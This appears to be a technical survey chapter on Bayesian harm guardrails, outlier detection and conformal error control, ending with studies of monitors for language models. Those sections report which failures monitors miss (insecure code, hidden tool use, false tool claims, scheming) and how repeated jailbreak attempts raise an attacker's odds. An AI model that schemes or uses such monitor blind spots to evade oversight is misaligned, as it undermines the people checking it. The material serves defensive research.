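When outcomes are random, data seldom rule out a theory completely, so Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) keep the theories with enough posterior weight in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. They want a guardrail that blocks actions too likely to cause harm, but "harm" can be any yes-or-no event to which the theories assign a probability.

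They compare the theories to a committee in which one member is right, but no one knows which. A vote can overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct one. The table shows three theories' predictions for an action.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.50 |

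The posterior average probability of harm is 8.3%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 10% would allow the action, even though it has a 90% chance of causing harm if B is true.

Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, B stays because its weight of 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98, and C drops out because its weight of 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. They use the weights only to choose which theories to keep. The highest probability of harm among the kept theories is 0.90, so the guardrail blocks the action. Taking the lowest probability as well turns the distribution into an interval from 0.001 to 0.90.

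The theorem for this set assumes a countable collection of theories that includes the true one, with prior weight p\* > 0. If α < δp\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(H | true theory, data, x) ≤ max over kept theories τ of P(H | τ, data, x)

at every time step and for every x. The observations don't have to be independent or come from one fixed distribution. The proof has three steps:

1. Because the true theory generates the data, 1 divided by its posterior weight never increases on average as data arrive.
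2. A positive quantity with this property has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δp\*.
3. Since δp\* is greater than α, the true theory then stays in the set, and the maximum is at least as high as its prediction.

The first two steps don't use the new input x, so the bound also holds for outliers. But the developer doesn't know p\* and has to guess how small it might be. If p\* is 0.01, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.0005.

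The paper also proves a weaker bound that needs no set. The bound is the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, divided by δp\*. In the example this gives 0.072/0.0005 = 144, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the theories are all distinct, and the true theory has positive prior weight, then the posterior converges to the true theory. After some finite number of observations, the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm, and continues to do so from then on. The theorem does not limit how many observations this takes.

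The posterior average could also support a guarantee, but only with a far lower threshold. As long as the true theory's weight is at least 0.0005, the average is at least 0.0005 times the true probability of harm. Blocking every action with an average above 0.005% would therefore keep the true probability of harm to at most 10% for each allowed action, but would also block many harmless actions.

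### Whether the guardrail leaves anything to do

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at first. A reward above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the game. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions and rewards were both rare. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one based on the posterior average. But the true rule had a prior weight of about 0.001, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any α above that.

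An earlier method that used the same kind of set abstained much less often. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that imitates a human demonstrator. The program's probability of taking each action is the lowest that any kept model gives that action, and it asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one of two kept models gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5, the program takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2.

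In a toy test with 531,441 possible demonstrators and an α of 10⁻¹⁴, the program asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps. Only three steps in eight called for a real decision, and it asked on about 4% of those. Each question produced a new example of the demonstrator's behaviour, which helped settle the disagreement. The guardrail in the game got no data from the actions it blocked, and a game lasted at most 25 steps.

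### When the premises fail

If the true theory has no prior weight, the posterior can become confident and wrong. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and two theories biased in opposite directions. If the theories give heads probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, then after 45 heads in 100 tosses the first is about 4,800 times as likely as the second. With α = 0.001, the set contains only the first theory, so the interval for the probability of heads is the single point 0.3, although the true value is 0.5. Later tosses can reverse this, and the posterior swings between the two theories forever. Li, Littman and Walsh likewise left open how to adapt their framework to a true function outside the class.

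The search over hypotheses must also be feasible. For y = wx, it only needs to check the two extreme values of w that fit the data, but *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) notes that storing a whole version space can take exponential memory. Kalai and Kanade have an efficient algorithm for linear regression, but not for regression in general. An ensemble of neural networks samples only a few of the models that fit, so the range of its predictions isn't guaranteed to include those of every such model. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to find cautious theories, and list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem.

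Those errors may be largest on unfamiliar inputs. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) studies a learned approximation to a Bayesian mixture whose expected error in training is at most η. In an environment with prior weight w, the error can grow in proportion to κη/w, where κ measures how much more common a situation is in use than in training. If w is 1/1,000 and κ is 100, κ/w is 100,000. Situations that never occur in training don't affect the training loss, so the predictions there could be anything.

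### Follow-ups that return to the average

Two later proposals return to the posterior average, which avoids searching for a worst case. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes the average cautious by adding a very large possible loss to the agent's prior. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows a reward of −L. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1. With L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L permanently triggers this, even if the agent otherwise expects the maximum reward.

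If the true environment is in the mixture, the expected number of these handovers has an upper bound proportional to L. If L is large enough, the agent's own policy is never the first to cause an event that a sufficiently short program can recognise. This method is closer to novelty detection than the others, but it also blocks harmless novelty. The ideal agent is not computable.

The other proposal is Scientist AI, a design from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) train a predictor to approximate the posterior average. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted odds of harm from releasing it are too far above those from withholding it. The safety result is relative to the posterior, and the paper leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. With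 the three theories in the table, a predictor that matched the posterior average exactly would output 0.083 even if B were true.

### Undetermined answers and outliers

A wide range means that the data don't determine the answer, not that the input is an outlier. In the linear example the range has a width of 0.2|x|, so an outlier at x = 0 would look more familiar than the training data, like the all-black image for a ReLU network without bias terms. Conversely, an ordinary new input can be undetermined, as with the million hypotheses that each label one input positive. Li, Littman and Walsh mention anomaly detection as a possible use of KWIK, but it would find only inputs whose outcomes earlier examples don't determine.

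New classes of object are harder still. If every hypothesis labels each photograph "cat" or "dog", none of them is right about an aeroplane, so the true function is outside the hypothesis class and the guarantee doesn't apply. If the hypotheses all rely on elongation, they may agree that the aeroplane is a "dog", and the learner will give that answer instead of abstaining. Adding a "neither" label lets the hypothesis class include the true function, but photographs of cats and dogs alone can't show where "neither" begins. Unless the developer restricts the hypothesis class, some hypotheses will also label the next ordinary cat "neither", and the learner will abstain on the cat as well as the aeroplane.

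## Outlier detection in the monitoring of language models

Companies that deploy language models often use a second model, called a monitor, to read conversations and flag unsafe ones. The usual monitor is a guard model, a classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Like a cat-dog classifier shown an aeroplane, a guard model can face inputs unlike its training data, because language models sometimes fail in ways that the labelled conversations don't include. An outlier detector may catch some of these failures, but it may also flag conversations that are unusual but harmless.

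### The MOOD benchmark

Existing guard models are hard to test on unseen failures because their developers have already trained them on most known kinds. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own monitors on a dataset that leaves out seven known kinds of failure. The dataset has about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and 534,000 general instruction-following examples. The seven omitted kinds became the test sets of their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

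In four of the sets, the prompts differ from the training data. They cover jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), false claims about tools, hidden tool use and insecure code. In the other three, only the responses differ, because the assistant schemes, flatters the user to an extreme degree, or tries to control them.

The researchers used a language model as a judge to check whether the training data contained these failures. The judge usually found matches in under 1% of training conversations, but for controlling behaviour it found them in 7.8% of the labelled conversations. The researchers attribute most matches to errors by the judge. Any real matches would help explain why the guard model did best on the controlling behaviour set.

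Each monitor flags conversations that score above a threshold, which the researchers set so that the monitor flags 1% of 2,160 safe in-distribution conversations. By the Beta formula for conformal thresholds, about 95% of calibration sets of this size would give a false-alarm rate between 0.6% and 1.4% on new safe conversations. The researchers also used the 2,160 conversations to tune some of the scores, so a strict guarantee would need a calibration set that wasn't used for tuning.

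### Four kinds of detector

Only the first of the four detectors uses a distribution over label predictions. It is an ensemble of five guard models, and its score is the highest probability of "unsafe" that any of them gives. This score is the upper end of a probability interval and doesn't measure disagreement, since it is 0.9 whether all five models give 0.9 or one gives 0.9 and the others give 0.1. The benchmark therefore doesn't test mutual information or interval length.

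The second detector is a language model trained to predict the text of safe conversations. Its score is perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave each token (a word or part of a word). The score comes from a single model's distribution over the next token, and it measures how unusual the text is rather than uncertainty about whether the conversation is safe.

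The third is the Mahalanobis distance, which Feng and colleagues measured from the guard model's average internal activations on safe training conversations. It does not use a distribution over predictions.

For the fourth, they tuned a model to follow instructions without showing it safety labels. They then prompted it to rate how well a conversation complies with written principles, or to state how certain it is about this. The model writes this certainty as a number, rather than computing it from an ensemble or posterior.

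To combine a guard model with a detector, the researchers add the two scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x).

They choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so the choice uses no outliers.

### What the detectors caught

The table shows the share of conversations flagged by monitors built on the language model Gemma 2 9B. For the unsafe sets, this share is the detection rate, which the paper calls recall.

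| Conversations | Guard model | Ensemble of five | Guard + perplexity | Guard + distance | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
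| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Harmless, in Swahili | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Adding both detectors raises the paper's headline average from 38.8% to 45.7%, but that average includes the familiar failures. On the seven unseen kinds of failure alone, detection rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. The gain also depends on the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, no combination raises the headline average by more than 2.3 percentage points.

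The improvement is large for jailbreaks and scheming, but almost no monitor catches the failures that involve tools or code. The full combination flags 0.6% of the insecure code and 0.7% of the false claims about tools. It flags 1% of safe conversations by design, so flagging conversations at random at that rate would catch more of these failures.

Perplexity fails on these sets because it averages over the whole conversation. Suppose −log p is 1 for ordinary tokens. If ten tokens in a 500-token conversation have a value of 6, the average is 1.1 and perplexity rises only from 2.7 to 3.0. If instead half the tokens have a value of 2, as might happen when a reply is flattering throughout, perplexity rises to 4.5.

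The distance detector depends on what the guard model's activations represent. Feng and colleagues plotted a larger model's activations and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Detection improved least, in relative terms, for failures that also lay near this line, such as flattery. The guard model had learned to tell safe from unsafe, and its activations could omit other differences, just as an image classifier placed unfamiliar dogs among the cats.

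The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model. Its members' outputs were highly correlated, so there was little disagreement to use. Taking the maximum also raises the scores of safe conversations, which raises the threshold. An ensemble built on Qwen2.5 7B did slightly better than a single guard model, with a headline average of 33.5% against 32.0%.

The instruction-tuned model averaged 18.2% with its ratings and 10.3% with its stated uncertainty. It occasionally gave safe conversations very poor ratings, which forced the threshold to an extreme. With the other five base models, the ratings detected nothing. Adding the stated uncertainty to the Gemma guard model, however, raised the headline average to 41.2%.

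### Larger models and more varied training data

With Qwen2.5, adding detectors helped slightly more than using a much larger guard model. Adding both detectors to the 1.5-billion-parameter guard model raised its headline average from 29.3% to 36.7%, while the 32-billion-parameter guard model reached 36.0% without them. This didn't hold for Gemma 2, where the smallest guard model with both detectors reached 34.8% and the largest without them reached 40.4%. The researchers suspect that they trained the largest Gemma model with unsuitable settings, in which case the true gap would be larger.

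Training on more varied labels improved detection more than adding the detectors did. When Feng and colleagues added six of the seven unseen sets to the training data of the 9-billion-parameter guard model and tested it on the seventh, it caught 51.8% on average, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Some of this gain comes from similarities between the sets, two of which involve tools. The gain was also uneven, as detection rose to 81.6% for scheming but only to 1.9% for insecure code. A developer can collect such labels only for kinds of failure someone has already thought of.

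### The cost of harmless outliers

The Swahili set contains 500 safe, machine-translated conversations. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the distance detector it flagged 98.4%. The detector correctly identified these conversations as outliers, since the training data had almost no Swahili, but they were not unsafe.

Suppose the monitor checks a million harmless conversations a day, 1% of them in Swahili. It would flag about 9,840 of the 10,000 Swahili conversations and 9,900 of the other 990,000, so one uncommon language would double the reviewers' work.

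Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced the share flagged to 7.6% without changing the average detection rate. This fix takes little data, but someone has to notice the problem first, and each new kind of harmless outlier needs its own examples. The benchmark has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it can't measure whether the change made the detector more likely to miss them.

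*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses outlier detection without a guard model. Its detector, T3, was trained only on safe English text. T3 converts each prompt into vectors with three embedding models and compares the prompt's nearest neighbours with those of safe prompts. With its threshold set to catch 95% of harmful inputs, one version had a false-alarm rate of 2.0% on a set of offensive social-media posts. The rate was 59% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and 25% on OR-Bench, which tests whether a monitor wrongly flags harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

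The low rate on social-media posts may partly reflect a difference in style, because the safe examples were mostly instructions to an assistant. The tests in other languages have a similar weakness. T3 had an AUROC of about 0.98 in each of 14 languages on one benchmark, but the safe examples came from its own English corpus. A detector that flagged everything in German would also do well on the German test, and MOOD's Swahili results suggest that this is a real risk.

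T3 also performed near chance when the safe and harmful examples were the preferred and rejected responses from the same dataset. The "safe" responses included a lot of profanity, and many pairs were almost identical. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that outlier detection needs carefully chosen safe examples and a clear separation between safe and harmful text.

### Error control for prompts and emails

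Conformal methods can limit false alarms in language data, as they do for images. Lee and colleagues tested their full conformal method with 2,000 benign reference prompts and 100 new prompts, 20 of them malicious. Their twelve candidate detectors combined three embedding models with four sizes of isolation forest. For each new prompt, the method chose three detectors and combined their scores, using e-values to keep the false discovery rate within targets from 10% to 40%. Across 1,000 repetitions, it generally caught more malicious prompts than methods that split the reference data, even when those methods used the detector that turned out best.

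The guarantee applied in this test because the researchers drew all benign prompts at random from one pool. In deployment, new prompts arrive later than the reference prompts and may come from different users. Malicious prompts are also likely to be much rarer than one in five, which would require far more reference data.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested conformal p-values on email filters. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, and prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to estimate the probability that an email was phishing. They then compared a threshold tuned on validation data with a conformal threshold based on 2,000 legitimate emails, both with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. About 71% of the unwanted emails were spam rather than phishing.

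| Classifier | Distinct scores | False alarms, tuned | Detection, tuned | False alarms, conformal | Detection, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o, average of three runs | 105 | 1.9% | 88.2% | 0.5% | 73.2% |

The conformal threshold met the target every time, but detection fell sharply for GPT-4o. The model gave only ten different scores, and any threshold must treat emails with the same score alike. No threshold gave a false-alarm rate between 0.1% and 1.5%, so under a 1% limit the filter had to use the lower rate. Averaging three runs produced finer scores and recovered some of the lost detection. Breaking ties at random raised detection to 80.0%, but 17% of decisions depended on a random number, and the filter could accept an email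 it had flagged earlier.

The false-alarm rate also exceeded its target when the legitimate mail changed. When calibrated on emails from the company Enron, BERT flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from another collection, SpamAssassin, compared with 1.1% when calibrated on SpamAssassin itself. The total variation distance between the old and new legitimate mail bounds how far the rate can exceed its target, but a developer rarely knows that distance.

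### When users adapt

An attacker who rewrites a harmful prompt doesn't affect the limit on false alarms, as Bista and colleagues point out for phishing, unless the attacker can also influence the calibration set. If a company assumes that conversations without complaints are safe and calibrates on them, harmful ones will enter the set and can raise the threshold. The remedy for harmless outliers has the same weakness, so a person should check the added examples.

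Legitimate users also adapt by rephrasing requests after a refusal, using new features and asking about the latest news, and each of these can break exchangeability with older conversations. One user's messages also resemble one another, so a harmless user with an unusual style may trigger many false alarms. A developer should keep each user's conversations together when splitting the data, as with measurements from the same engine. Bista and colleagues also recommend collecting fresh calibration data after any change to the classifier or its prompt.

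Detection rates on fixed test sets don't carry over to attackers who can try again. If a monitor catches 70% of jailbreaks and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes five attempts has an 83% chance of getting at least one through. But the monitor also has a 99.8% chance of flagging at least one of the five, so a company that reviews whole accounts could still find the attacker.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui et al., 2026) uses such repetition to detect new attack methods. For each prompt in a stream of attacks, its detector, Persist-3, computes a conformal p-value under every known method. It then averages −log p over the last ten prompts for each method, much as Fisher's test combines p-values, and takes the lowest average. It raises an alarm when the lowest average stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, which means that no single known method explains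 the recent prompts.

The detector Persist-3 raised no false alarms in 1,835 streams that each came from a single known attack method, and it detected 46% of the switches to an unseen method. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%, also without false alarms. On a different split of the same data, Persist-3 raised 10 false alarms in 2,425 streams and detected 41% of the switches. All of these false alarm counts come from known attacks, so they don't show how often the detector would flag harmless users.

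The theory behind Persist-3 assumes that the scores stay fixed and that prompts are independent draws from one distribution until the attacker switches method. An attacker who revises each prompt after seeing the reply violates the second assumption. Persist-3 also needs 12 prompts from a new method before the old one stops affecting its decision. Qian and colleagues found that its detection rate fell when attackers switched faster, especially when they alternated between known and unseen methods. New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. Across eleven methods, the detection rate correlated at 0.98 with distance from the nearest known method, measured by the average of −log p.
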